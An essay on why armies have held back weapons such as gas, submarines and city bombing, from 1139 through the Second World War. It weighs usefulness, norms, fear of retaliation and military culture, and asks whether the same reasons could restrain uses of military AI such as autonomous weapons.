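# Why armies have held back new weapons in war, and whether the same reasons apply to AI

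## What restraint means and how it might be explained

Restraint in war means that one side does not use a weapon it has, or does not use it in a certain way, although it could expect some gain from doing so. States at war have mostly used the weapons they had, including ones they had promised to limit, and Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, treat successful limits as exceptions that need explaining. Those exceptions have become more relevant in practice because armed forces now build artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons and headquarters, while diplomats argue over whether and how to limit it.

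The Second World War shows why the exceptions are hard to explain. Between the wars, governments and public opinion had singled out three kinds of warfare as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets from the air, and poison gas. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, points out that Britain and Germany went to war wanting limits on all three and considered all three militarily significant. Submarine warfare soon exceeded those limits and the bombing of cities followed, but neither side used gas against the other. The enemies, the stakes and the general disapproval were the same in all three cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

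Much of what looks like restraint falls outside the definition. A navy that spares merchant ships because it has no submarines is not showing restraint, and neither is an army that carries gas shells through a ten-day campaign without meeting the dug-in enemy they were meant for. Leaving a weapon unused because it does not work is also excluded. This last exclusion is hard to apply precisely, because limited usefulness is also one of the main explanations of restraint. Non-use counts as restraint only if the weapon offered at least a small gain, since one can then ask why that gain was not enough.

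A state can practise restraint while it stockpiles a weapon, trains with it and threatens to use it. It can also rule out some uses and allow others. In the First World War both sides used gas on the battlefield, but governments rejected calls to use it on enemy cities (Michaels, 2024, *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*). Many limits cover only first use, which means using a restricted weapon before any other side in the war does. They still allow retaliation in kind, which means responding to a weapon's use with the same weapon.

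### Why non-use proves no motive

Tannenwald (2009), in *Explaining non-use*, opens with Sherlock Holmes's dog that did nothing in the night. Holmes could explain the silence because he knew what dogs normally do and could think of only one good reason for this one to keep quiet. Historians of weapons are seldom in that position. Germany used no gas against Poland in 1939, Norway in 1940 or Greece in 1941, although none of these countries was likely to reply with gas and Britain had not offered to do so for them. Michaels gives three plausible reasons: gas offered no military advantage, Hitler and his generals had bad memories of it from the First World War, or Germany feared hostile foreign opinion and a chemical arms race. Michaels leans towards the last, but the fact that Germany did not use gas is consistent with all three.

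Documents are an imperfect guide to motives. Ministers may record a noble reason and keep a prudent one to themselves, or do the reverse to look hard-headed. If a war cabinet never discussed gas, its members may have found the idea unthinkable, or they may have thought gas was a poor weapon. There can also be more than one motive. Michaels finds that fear of retaliation and fear of a damaged reputation both weighed heavily against gassing cities in the First World War. If either motive would have been enough on its own, it may be impossible to say which one caused the restraint.

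What one can do is ask where the possible motives would lead to different behaviour, and look there.

### Four explanations

Scholars of nuclear weapons usually divide the reasons for non-use into rational calculation and moral norms. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, object that each category covers several mechanisms, which can have opposite effects. Generals may hold back a weapon because they think it useless or because they fear retaliation. Both reasons are calculations, but only the second depends on what the enemy has. It is therefore better to treat usefulness, fear of retaliation and norms separately, and to add the culture of military organisations, which doesn't fit well under either calculation or norms.

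The simplest explanation for restraint is that the weapon has limited military usefulness, meaning that it adds little to the chance of winning compared with the available alternatives. A gas that kills reliably may still be of little use to an army whose high explosive does the same job without masks, special stores or a favourable wind. If this is the reason, any army in the same tactical position will hold back, whether its enemy is weak or strong. Restraint will end when the weapon improves or when an army faces a battle in which nothing else will work. Staff papers should consist mostly of comparisons of shells needed, ground gained and men lost, with little about enemy retaliation and less about shame. There is good support for considering this explanation first. Scharre and Lamberth report that Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who separately studied past attempts to regulate weapons,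 agree that effectiveness is arguably the most important influence on the outcome. But Scharre and Lamberth add that it would be too simple to conclude that states never restrict a weapon of military value.

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct, whether or not it is law. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it, whatever the gain. If norms explain restraint, states that accept them should hold back even when the weapon would help and the enemy cannot retaliate. Legro notes that the Allies found it acceptable to burn Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some considered gas illegitimate for the same task, a contrast that is hard to explain by usefulness alone. Evidence of norms in the records would be moral language in private papers, worry about opinion at home and in neutral countries, or no mention of the weapon as an option.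 War plans for the weapon are weaker counter-evidence than they seem. Legro uses "taboo" for a stigma in public and international opinion, and notes that military staffs keep planning for such weapons despite it.

Whether a norm holds in a particular case depends on exactly what it forbids. Goddard and Larkin separate the belief that nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves from the belief that they are wrong because they kill civilians in great numbers. Using a small, accurate nuclear weapon against an isolated bunker would be as wrong as any other nuclear strike under the first belief, but might be acceptable under the second. They also stress that people argue about norms, so a government that wants to use a weapon will look for a description of the case that the norm does not cover. A leader can also obey a norm without sharing it. Michaels uses "self-deterrence" for restraint that comes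 from fearing consequences other than those the enemy has threatened, and one such consequence is the revulsion of allies and voters.

If restraint comes from fear of retaliation, by contrast, it should depend on the enemy's means. A state would hold back against opponents who could answer in kind, or whose allies could, but not against others. It would stop holding back once the enemy's stocks were gone, its own defences were good enough, or it had nothing left to lose. Such restraint is often reciprocal, with each side keeping to the limit only as long as the other does. Scharre and Lamberth stress this reciprocity, arguing that militaries at war fear enemy reprisal and care little for international disapproval. The archives should contain intelligence estimates of the enemy's stocks, studies of how the state's own cities would fare under attack, and threats passed between governments.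 The evidence must show what leaders believed, because they could be deterred by weapons the enemy did not have.

Goddard and Larkin distinguish the damage retaliation could do from its credibility, meaning how likely the enemy is to carry it out. A moderate reply that a state expects may deter it more than a devastating one it considers unlikely. They also describe states that spare an unarmed enemy for fear of setting a precedent that others will follow in later wars. This is still a fear of retaliation in a loose sense, but it contradicts the prediction that states will show weak enemies no mercy.

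One explanation for restraint is organisational culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about the right way to fight. Older theories of military organisation, as Legro describes them, imply that all armed forces will favour the offensive and resist limits, because they have similar structures and tasks. Legro argues that services differ, and that the difference matters most after an accident. Suppose an enemy pilot bombs the wrong town. A service that believes in bombing towns will treat the attack as deliberate and press for retaliation. One that sees little point in bombing towns will accept that it was a mistake, play it down and try to reassure the other side. Culture can therefore affect inadvertent escalation, in which a side crosses a limit its leaders did not intend to cross.

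On this view, two countries under the same treaty and facing the same danger may behave differently, and one country may keep a limit at sea but break it in the air. The identity of the enemy matters little. Doctrine, exercises, training and correspondence from before the war are better evidence of the cause than cabinet minutes, because ministers in wartime depend on officers who have a near-monopoly of expertise and plans that are hard to change at short notice. The evidence has to predate the war because it is circular to infer a service's culture from its wartime conduct and then use that culture to explain the conduct. One objection is that beliefs about the right way to fight merely reflect a country's strategic position, in which case culture would explain nothing that a weapon's usefulness doesn't already explain. Legro disputes this, and the submarine and bombing campaigns are the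 cases on which to test it.

Individual leaders and law are not listed separately because they influence restraint through these four explanations. A leader's hatred of gas acts as a private norm or affects the leader's judgement of what gas could achieve. It can be unusually influential because governments reserved the decision to use gas for the highest level. A treaty may strengthen a norm by putting it into words. It may also make reciprocity easier by supplying a focal point, a simple and conspicuous line such as "no gas" that enemies can settle on without talking. Over the years it may change a service's culture by changing what officers learn and what the ministry buys. Scharre and Lamberth note that restraint has sometimes rested on tacit agreement without a treaty, and that the rules for submarines and bombers demanded conduct that crews found hard to keep up in war.

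### An invented case

Suppose two neighbours, Norland and Sudland, fight for two years over a mountain border. Both have shells filled with a blinding vapour, but neither fires one. Norland may hold back because its capital is within range of Sudland's guns and it fears retaliation. It may also hold back because of a norm, since it has signed a treaty against the vapour and its newspapers call the weapon barbarous. Both explanations predict that Norland won't fire the shells, so two years of non-use is not evidence for one over the other.

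Suppose Norland is also fighting a militia in its eastern hills that has no vapour, no long-range guns and no ally willing to retaliate on its behalf. We would expect Norland to use the shells against the militia if it has been holding back for fear of retaliation, but not if it has been following a norm.

If the shells stay in store, the norm looks much the better explanation. Fear could still explain the restraint, because Norland may have thought that Sudland would take any use, even in the hills, as permission to begin. Norland may also have doubted that the shells would be useful, since a militia scattered in small bands might be a poor target for vapour. A staff paper estimating that the shells would clear the hills in a week would rule out that last explanation. Minutes in which ministers reject the plan as disgraceful, without mentioning Sudland, would count heavily against fear.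 Real cases rarely supply all of this evidence, but a second enemy who cannot reply in kind is often the most informative thing to look for.

### Kinds of military AI

Unlike gas or the submarine, AI is a general-purpose technology with far more civilian uses than military ones. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on particular uses may be possible. Whether armies would hold back "AI" is therefore too broad a question, but it can be asked separately about five distinct uses.

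An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have spent years on the wording of a definition. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) meets under the United Nations convention on certain conventional weapons. Its draft description, in *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The description still applies if a person set the parameters of the weapon's targets beforehand. The group's chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128 and called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

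According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. The chair also distinguished a particular formation that the attackers have picked out themselves from a class of targets within which the machine chooses. The description still covers a machine that chooses within a class. Because the description depends on capability, an army could own thousands of autonomous weapons and still show restraint by requiring an operator to approve each strike. The enemy would see the same drones whether or not an operator had to approve their strikes, which complicates verification, or checking that the other side keeps to a limit.

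The argument continued after agreement on the text. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a similar lack of agreed meaning around the American military's push for AI in weapons. Human control is even harder to define. It generally means that people must keep effective judgement over the use of force. The 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", through measures such as limits on the area, duration and number of attacks and a way of switching the weapon off in time. Turkey joined the consensus in 2026 on the understanding that this wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

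A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a person, who then decides. The person's role formally distinguishes the system from an autonomous weapon, but how much the two differ in practice depends on how long the person examines each proposal and how often they reject one. An officer who approves targets after a few seconds each exercises less judgement than the word "decides" suggests. Restraint here would mostly mean limiting how the system is used, for example by capping the number of proposals an officer may approve in an hour or requiring a second opinion for certain kinds of target.

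AI in nuclear command covers software that helps to detect an attack, assess it, advise leaders or pass on their orders. Much of it would be ordinary decision support if the consequences of an error were not so severe. The limit at issue is narrow and requires only that a human make the decision to launch.

Cyber agents are programs that find weaknesses in computer networks and break in, choosing many of the steps themselves. Their attacks need not injure anyone, and victims may not know for months that an attack took place or who ordered it. A state could hold back by sparing some targets, such as hospitals, or by not letting agents run unsupervised.

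Language models used for planning are the furthest from a weapon in the usual sense. They are trained on very large amounts of text, and military staff can use them to summarise intelligence, draft orders or play the enemy in a war game. They are a form of decision support, but they come from the same products that civilians use. A staff officer can start relying on one without any minister or general having decided to adopt it, so there may be no moment when anybody chooses between use and restraint.

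## Early weapon bans and the First World War

The best-known early weapon ban is also the standard example of an ineffective one. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a general council of the Catholic Church, forbade the use of crossbowmen and archers against Christians. Rulers kept hiring them, and within a few decades the crossbow was in general use. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban had little to do with cruelty. A crossbow let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, so the nobility had good reason to call it devilish. Scharre and Lamberth reject the rival theory that churchmen objected to killing from a distance, because ordinary bows had a longer range and had met no objections. But the decree names archers too, and *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a Polish article on the church's view of war, also finds that the council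 prohibited both weapons, apparently without much effect on armies. The ordinary bow took years to master, so fear of untrained crossbowmen can hardly have been the whole motive.

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603 to 1867, is the usual counter-example. Scharre and Lamberth, drawing on a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, say the government put gunsmiths on salaries, ordered very few guns and let the samurai go back to the sword for 250 years. In *Giving Up the Gun*, Enomoto (2018) reports that Japanese historians reject this account because the archives don't support it. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, for instance, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors owned 200. Alexander Astroth, however, still holds that the shoguns deliberately ended gun-making and innovation, and that peace alone does not explain the decline (quoted by the blogger lupusyonderboy, 2021,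 in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*).

On either reading, Japan had almost no wars in these years, so there was little restraint in war to explain. Enomoto describes a smaller case that fits the definition better, an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither would shoot at the other. Rebels took guns to uprisings but fired them only as signals, and in the mid-eighteenth century the central government generally forbade lords to fire on villagers who had not used guns. This looks like reciprocity, but Enomoto puts more weight on legitimacy, because a lord who shot villagers risked losing their acceptance of his rule.

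### The Hague declarations of 1899

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments signed three declarations on new weapons: gas projectiles, expanding bullets, and explosives dropped from balloons. Each declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying once a country that was not a party joined the war.

In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the parties gave up projectiles whose "sole object" was "the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Read literally, this did not cover gas released by other means or shells that scattered both gas and splinters. Price (1995) notes in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* that nobody had yet developed such shells, so the delegates had no experience to guide them. Germany, France and Russia ratified in 1900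 and Britain joined in 1907, according to the list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. The United States did not join, so under the declaration's own terms its entry into the First World War in 1917 released all the parties, though the armies had long stopped observing the declaration by then.

The balloon declaration had a simpler gap in that it expired. The ban in ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature". Governments were unsure what flying machines would be able to do and worried about undefended cities; they did not think a bomb from a balloon hurt more than a shell from a cannon. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* records that the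 ban lapsed in September 1905. Britain and the United States ratified a renewal, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan do not appear even as signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907). Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany launched its airship attacks of 1914 despite the Hague prohibitions, but neither balloon declaration bound Germany by then. A 1907 rule against bombarding undefended towns remained, but it left room for argument about which towns were undefended.

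Only the declaration on bullets held. Its parties renounced bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", and Coupland and Loye (2003) judge in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* that states have widely adhered to it. Police forces and hunters prefer expanding bullets because they stop a target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit someone else, so uselessness is a poor explanation for the restraint. Against an army, however, the extra stopping power was a modest gain, since an ordinary rifle bullet puts most soldiers out of action. Britain had the most to lose. Its delegate defended the bullet at The Hague as necessary against "savage" enemies who kept charging after an ordinary bullet had hit them. Few other armies used expanding bullets, so they gave up little by accepting the ban.

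Britain nonetheless went back to ordinary bullets in the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, after a public outcry over its use of expanding bullets in Sudan. It joined the declaration in 1907. These decisions seem to reflect a norm against expanding bullets, but British military advisers had recommended joining only if everyone else accepted the ban, because they feared facing an enemy with better bullets. Any country with an ammunition factory could have retaliated with expanding bullets of its own, so norms and fear of retaliation both favored restraint.

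### How gas came into use

The declaration on gas lasted a few weeks into the war, if tear gas counts. French troops threw tear-gas grenades in August 1914 and gave them up because the gas thinned out in the open. Germany then fired 3,000 projectiles filled with an irritant at British troops at Neuve-Chapelle in October, without effect. On 31 January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians at Bolimów, where the cold turned the gas to liquid. These failures led the Germans to try another way of delivering gas. On 22 April 1915, soldiers directed by the chemist Fritz Haber released chlorine from storage cylinders near Ypres in Belgium and let the wind carry it to the enemy (Faith 2016, *Gas Warfare*).

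Jones (2015), in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, puts the amount of gas at 150 tonnes, while Scharre and Lamberth say 170 tons, from 5,730 cylinders. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops and caused others to flee. Germany gained little from the gap in the line, partly because its infantry did not want to walk into the gas.

Britain and France protested that the attack was illegal. *Germany's Use of Chemical Warfare in World War I* describes two German defences. The first was that the Hague declaration covered only projectiles, and a cylinder is not a projectile. The second was that France had broken the rules first, and the Germans had captured a French document of February 1915 that described gas cartridges and grenades. The first argument was correct as a literal reading of the declaration, but it was less persuasive because Germany had already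 fired gas shells on two fronts. It also did not address a separate Hague rule against "poison or poisoned weapons", which, as NDU Press (2020) notes, all the major powers had ratified and which applied however the poison was delivered. The second argument was right about the order of events, but it compared a failed irritant with a gas that burned men's lungs.

The Allies began using gas themselves within months. The British released chlorine from cylinders at Loos, where the wind blew much of it back over their own men. Both sides then moved to gas shells, which did not need a favourable wind, and stopped pretending to comply with the declaration. By the end of the war they had fired 66 million gas shells containing 21 agents, among them phosgene and mustard gas.

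Jones puts the number of gas victims at half a million, while *The Use of Poison Gases in the First World War* puts it at a million. Scharre and Lamberth estimate about 90,000 deaths, less than one per cent of all deaths in the war. British official figures, which are often thought too low, list 180,983 men gassed, of whom 6,062, or about one in thirty, died. Masks and training account for much of this low death rate. Gas made fighting more miserable for everyone but did not decide the war.

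Nobody knew that in 1915, and the usefulness explanation fits this case well. The armies were stuck in trenches, and generals were ready to try a weapon that might break the line. Scharre and Lamberth add that Germany feared France would use gas first, a fear that false American newspaper reports of a deadly French gas shell may have fed. Deterrence theory predicts that a state will hold back if it fears retaliation, but fear of the enemy's gas had the opposite effect here, as it can when a state expects the enemy to use the weapon anyway.

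The norm did not prevent the attack at Ypres, but Germany argued that it had kept its word, which suggests that it cared about foreign opinion. Governments also continued to rule out gas attacks on cities. The norm therefore seems to have affected how far gas warfare went more than whether it began.

### Submarines and the price of ignoring neutrals

At the Hague conference of 1899, Russia also proposed a ban on submarines, but the other delegates voted it down. Many expected submarines to matter only in coastal defence. Submarines therefore remained under the same rules as surface warships. A warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop a merchant ship, search it for contraband, and see to the crew's safety before sinking it.

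A submarine could do this only by surfacing, which meant giving up its one advantage, concealment. It was then slow to escape and easy to ram, and it had no room for the crew of the ship it sank. German submarine crews nevertheless followed the rules at first. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, in effect blockading Germany. Germany replied in February 1915 by declaring a war zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, pointing out among other things that submarines could not in practice follow the rules.

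Britain had helped to make it dangerous for German submarines to surface and give a warning. It had begun arming merchant ships in 1913, and Winston Churchill told Parliament that the arms were for defence only. But the instructions to the ships' captains allowed them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and later they had orders to ram.

On 7 May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After American protests over this and another sinking, Germany ordered its submarines in August not to attack passenger ships without warning and to take care of the people on board. Attacks on merchant ships declined for the rest of 1915 and were intermittent through 1916. In January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate, Germany announced unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain. The United States broke off relations within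 days and declared war on Germany in April.

Fear of retaliation in kind explains little of this. The British blockade had already closed off much of Germany's sea trade, so British submarines could not have threatened much more of it. The Germans held back because they feared the United States, a neutral country, which is an example of what Michaels calls self-deterrence. This restraint depended on a norm, because Americans would have been less angry about a practice they thought acceptable, but it worked through American power. When German leaders decided that the submarine might win the war, they accepted the risk. The usefulness explanation accounts for the timing if usefulness means what the leaders expected in January 1917 rather than how the campaign turned out.

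### The rules between the wars

After the war, governments tried again to restrict all three weapons. The rule on gas was the simplest. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war and, for the first time, bacteriological ones. It covered gas released from cylinders as well as gas fired in shells. The Protocol did not forbid making or storing gas, and most countries joined with a reservation that it would cease to bind them towards any state that violated it. Price points out that these reservations, not the text itself, turned it into a promise of no first use. They made the Protocol a much weaker ban but better suited to reciprocity, since each government could keep its stocks and tell its enemies exactly what would release it from the promise.

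The rules for bombing were much less clear. The draft Hague Rules of Air Warfare of 1923 prohibited bombing meant to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets. Airmen could not attack a target if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, however, they could bomb a town if they reasonably presumed that the military concentration there was important enough to justify the danger to civilians. The enemy could not have told whether that presumption was honest. Governments never adopted the rules. In 1938 the League of Nations, the international body founded after the war, unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians, but it also left open how an airman could hit a factory in a city without hitting anything else.

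Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–1922. France and others replied that the fault lay in how Germany had used them. A 1922 treaty covering both submarines and gas never took effect because France did not ratify it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and the London Protocol of 1936 then repeated the old requirement to warn merchant ships and protect their crews, which the main navies abandoned in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth call these statements effectively pointless. That may be a little harsh, since Germany began the war with orders to obey them, but the drafters did not solve the practical problem of 1915. A complete ban on submarines would have been as clear as a ban on gas, but too many navies wanted submarines for one to be agreed.

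### Gas in Ethiopia

Ethiopia joined the 1899 declaration on gas on 9 August 1935, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, a week after it joined the 1907 declaration on balloons. Italy was massing troops on Ethiopia's borders and invaded in October. Italy had been a party to the gas declaration since 1900 and had also ratified the Geneva Protocol, but from December 1935 its aircraft dropped mustard gas bombs on Ethiopian troops. They later sprayed the gas, also hitting villages and livestock. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions for the invasion, but these did not cover oil. It lifted them in July 1936, after Ethiopia's capital fell.

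Italy's use of gas against Ethiopia resembles the case of Norland's eastern militia, but with the opposite result. Ethiopia had no gas and no ally willing to use gas on its behalf, so Italy had no retaliation to fear and used gas, as the retaliation explanation predicts. But an enemy without gas usually also lacks masks. Mustard gas was far more effective against Ethiopian soldiers, many of them barefoot, than against the equipped armies of 1918, so the usefulness explanation predicts Italy's conduct just as well.

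Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia suggests that norms do little to restrain armies, but the evidence is mixed. Italy denied using gas and later defended it as a reprisal for the mistreatment of prisoners, which shows that it expected condemnation. The norm may also never have fully covered enemies outside Europe. The 1139 decree protected only Christians, and British officers had accepted the use of a bullet in Sudan that they would not defend using in Europe. If Italian leaders thought of Ethiopians in the same way, they could gas them and still regard gas as wrong in a war between Europeans. Ethiopia had joined the treaties, which gave it a legal claim to equal treatment but no means of enforcing it.

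Organisational culture is the hardest of the four to judge here. Medieval armies adopted the crossbow despite contempt for it, but that contempt came from a social class, while Legro's argument concerns what a particular service has planned and trained to do. Italian forces had already used gas against rebels in Libya in the 1920s, so by 1935 they had some practice in treating it as an ordinary weapon of colonial war. That experience may have made Italian officers more willing to use gas, or both uses may simply have followed from the same lack of risk. Settling the question would take evidence from their pre-war planning.

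## Submarines and city bombing in the Second World War: the role of military culture

Historians do have evidence from pre-war planning in Britain and Germany, and Legro bases his case for organisational culture on it. He traces the failure of the limits on submarines and bombing partly to accidents, such as a captain sinking the wrong ship or a bomber crew missing its target by twenty miles. Some accidents helped end a limit, while others had no effect because the enemy let them pass. His book *Cooperation under Fire*, on the same three weapons, also covers deliberate decisions to break limits.

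### How beliefs could lead to accidents

The idea of organisational culture came from management researchers who wondered why Japanese firms did better than Western firms with much the same formal structure. Many concluded that the firms had different beliefs about how to work. Navies and air forces also have similar formal structures, so if two of them behave differently in the same war, their beliefs may be the reason.

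Most of the effect of military culture builds up in peacetime. A service that believes in a way of fighting buys the equipment for it, writes plans around it and trains its crews to do it. Officers who share the belief win promotion, and those who don't lose influence. After some years the favoured method looks better than the alternatives, partly because the service has put more money and thought into it. Intelligence staff notice reports that the method works and discount the rest. By the time war comes, the government has little equipment for any other way of fighting.

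Legro draws two predictions from this. Crews under stress will do what they have practised, so they will accidentally break a limit mainly when they have trained to act in ways it forbids. Depending on its beliefs, a service will also either exploit the enemy's accidents, for instance by encouraging the government to publicise them, or excuse them on thin evidence.

He compares culture with three older theories of accidental escalation. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian theorist of war, used the word "friction" for the mishaps that come between a plan and its result. On this view, accidents are random, though more likely when operations are complicated, fighting is intense and information is poor. The theory of the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions can frighten another, predicts accidental escalation where striking first brings a large advantage or where a side might lose its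 weapons by waiting. Traditional organisation theory assumes that all armed forces resist limits, so it predicts escalation with any weapon they have practised using.

### Three encounters at sea

Hitler began the war with strict orders that submarines obey the London Protocol's rules on merchant ships, because he hoped to avoid fighting Britain or America. Submarine captains received the rules as they put to sea in August 1939. Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, repeated the order by radio on 3 September, the day Britain declared war. Germany had little to gain by breaking the rules at once, because it had only 26 ocean-going submarines, and about a third of them could normally be on station at a time. Dönitz thought he needed 300.

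That evening the submarine U-30, on patrol 250 miles north-west of Ireland, torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia*. By Legro's count, 112 people died and 1,088 got into lifeboats. U-30's captain, Lemp, said he had taken the ship for an auxiliary cruiser, a civilian ship armed for war, because it was zigzagging and showed no lights. Legro writes that neither was true. He adds that the evening was clear and that U-30 came within 800 yards, close enough to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns. An honest mistake would be easier to believe if the *Athenia* really had been dark and zigzagging.

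Legro accepts that Lemp probably did not mean to sink a passenger liner, but argues that his training made this mistake more likely than others. Dönitz had revived the First World War doctrine of attacking enemy trade, and he taught his captains to be aggressive and never to miss an opportunity. Their training had covered so little about identifying types of ships that the navy had to explain the procedure to them on the eve of war. When the news reached Berlin, Hitler and Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, were convinced that no German submarine could have done it. Dönitz, who had trained the crews, thought one might well have. His reaction is some of the best evidence for the theory, because he judged by what he knew of his men rather than by their orders.

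The sinking then helped end the limit on attacking merchant ships. Britain declared it deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the London Protocol. German submariners cited those measures when they asked their superiors to lift the restrictions on them, and by October 1939 Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction.

A German naval staff memorandum of 22 September suggests that some officers badly wanted to be rid of the rules. It proposed giving silent approval to attacks on darkened ships in waters that only the British used, provided captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ship for a warship. At the Nuremberg trials Dönitz testified that the navy never sent out such an order. The memorandum was written after the *Athenia* was sunk, so it cannot explain that attack, but it is a reason to be careful about calling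 later sinkings accidents.

The first British submarine attack of the war was also a mistake. On 10 September the *Triton* sank the *Oxley*, another British submarine. The Royal Navy regarded the battleship as the "final arbiter" of war at sea and the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers. It wanted its own submarines to gather intelligence and occasionally attack warships, and it did not design them or train their crews to attack merchant ships. British submarines had a good record against other submarines in the First World War, and their listening gear was built for that task, while German gear was built to find merchant ships. Legro concludes that each navy had mistakenly sunk the kind of vessel it had trained to sink. The *Oxley* is weak evidence for this, because a crew that meets an unidentified submarine in wartime has good reason to fire whatever its service believes.

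The third encounter is more informative. On 12 December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. It could have fired safely from under water, but it surfaced and ordered the liner to stop for a search. A German aircraft then drove it off. Legro says the *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, which would have made it a lawful target. The *Salmon*'s captain wrote in his patrol report that he had considered himself bound by international law, and that his superiors had stressed this to all submarine captains at the start of the war.

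German captains had received much the same instruction, so orders alone do not explain why the two men acted differently, though training and doctrine may. But the British also had less to gain from breaking the rules, because their surface fleet had already cleared away much of Germany's merchant shipping. In the spring of 1940 Britain too began to attack merchant ships without restriction, so any restraint that came from the Royal Navy's culture lasted about eight months.

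### Two provocations in the air

At the start of the war, Britain and Germany agreed to avoid bombing civilians and undefended cities. In 1938 Britain had even considered giving up its naval blockade, its most effective weapon at sea, in exchange for limits on air warfare.

On the night of 11–12 May 1940, just after Germany invaded France and the Low Countries, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany. The attack may have been an accident, or, as the historian H. W. Koch has suggested, Bomber Command may have acted without permission. Legro finds the evidence inconclusive. The bombers struck the city again on 14–15 May, along with Aachen, and ministers showed little irritation when they heard of it. On 15 May the government approved a bombing offensive against Germany.

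Germany had made clear that its restraint depended on Britain's, yet it did not retaliate for the British raids. Hitler is said to have blamed them on someone panicking under the pressure of the battle in France, or on the Royal Air Force (RAF) acting on its own. Before France fell, the German air force, the Luftwaffe, attacked strategic targets during only one four-day period in June, when it bombed aircraft factories in Paris and fuel depots in Marseilles. This excludes its earlier bombing of Warsaw and Rotterdam. Historians still disagree about whether those were terror raids or attacks on defended cities.

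Legro attributes the lack of response to the Luftwaffe's beliefs. Its planning documents consistently ranked destroying enemy air power first, supporting the army and navy second, and anything like strategic bombing last. It even required its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which suited them to attacks near the front but made them worse at long-range bombing. Williamson Murray, a historian of the Luftwaffe, thinks it did have a strategic emphasis. Legro replies that some officers favoured strategic bombing but, unlike their counterparts in Britain, never came to dominate the service.

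There were other reasons to hold back that summer. *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study for the United States Air Force, points out that the Luftwaffe had no good bases for attacking Britain until it captured airfields in France and the Low Countries. Hitler also hoped that Britain would agree to a settlement once France had fallen, and he wanted to save terror attacks for the final blow against a beaten enemy. An air force of any culture might have held back under these conditions. Legro grants that the hope of peace explains part of the restraint, but argues that it cannot explain the restraint after July, when Britain had plainly refused to yield. The Luftwaffe's orders were then to defeat the RAF and support an invasion, and to use terror bombing only in retaliation. These orders support his case, though less than he suggests, because any country planning to invade Britain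 would have had to defeat the RAF first.

Britain reacted very differently to a German mistake. On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot aircraft factories and oil refineries about twenty miles east of London and dropped their bombs on the city, killing four people and doing little damage. The next day Churchill called for retaliation, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. Hitler was furious with the German crews for disregarding his orders and sent them to the infantry, whereas Lemp had received only a minimal rebuke for sinking the *Athenia*.

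Legro doubts that Churchill simply misread the raid as deliberate. Twelve aircraft would have been an odd start to a campaign against a capital city, and Britain may have known from intercepted messages that Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, although this claim rests on one uncorroborated interview. Churchill had also shown an interest in July in bombing Berlin, and had given 1 September as a planning date. He wanted to be able to retaliate for an attack on London, but the date suggests that he was not simply waiting for one.

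Since the First World War the RAF had taught that bombing the enemy's homeland was the best way to prevent a war or win one. Hugh Trenchard, its long-serving chief, claimed that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one. He kept officers who agreed with him and founded colleges that passed on the doctrine. From May 1940 the RAF pressed the government to bomb Germany, and RAF intelligence staff reported large effects on German morale, though they had little objective evidence.

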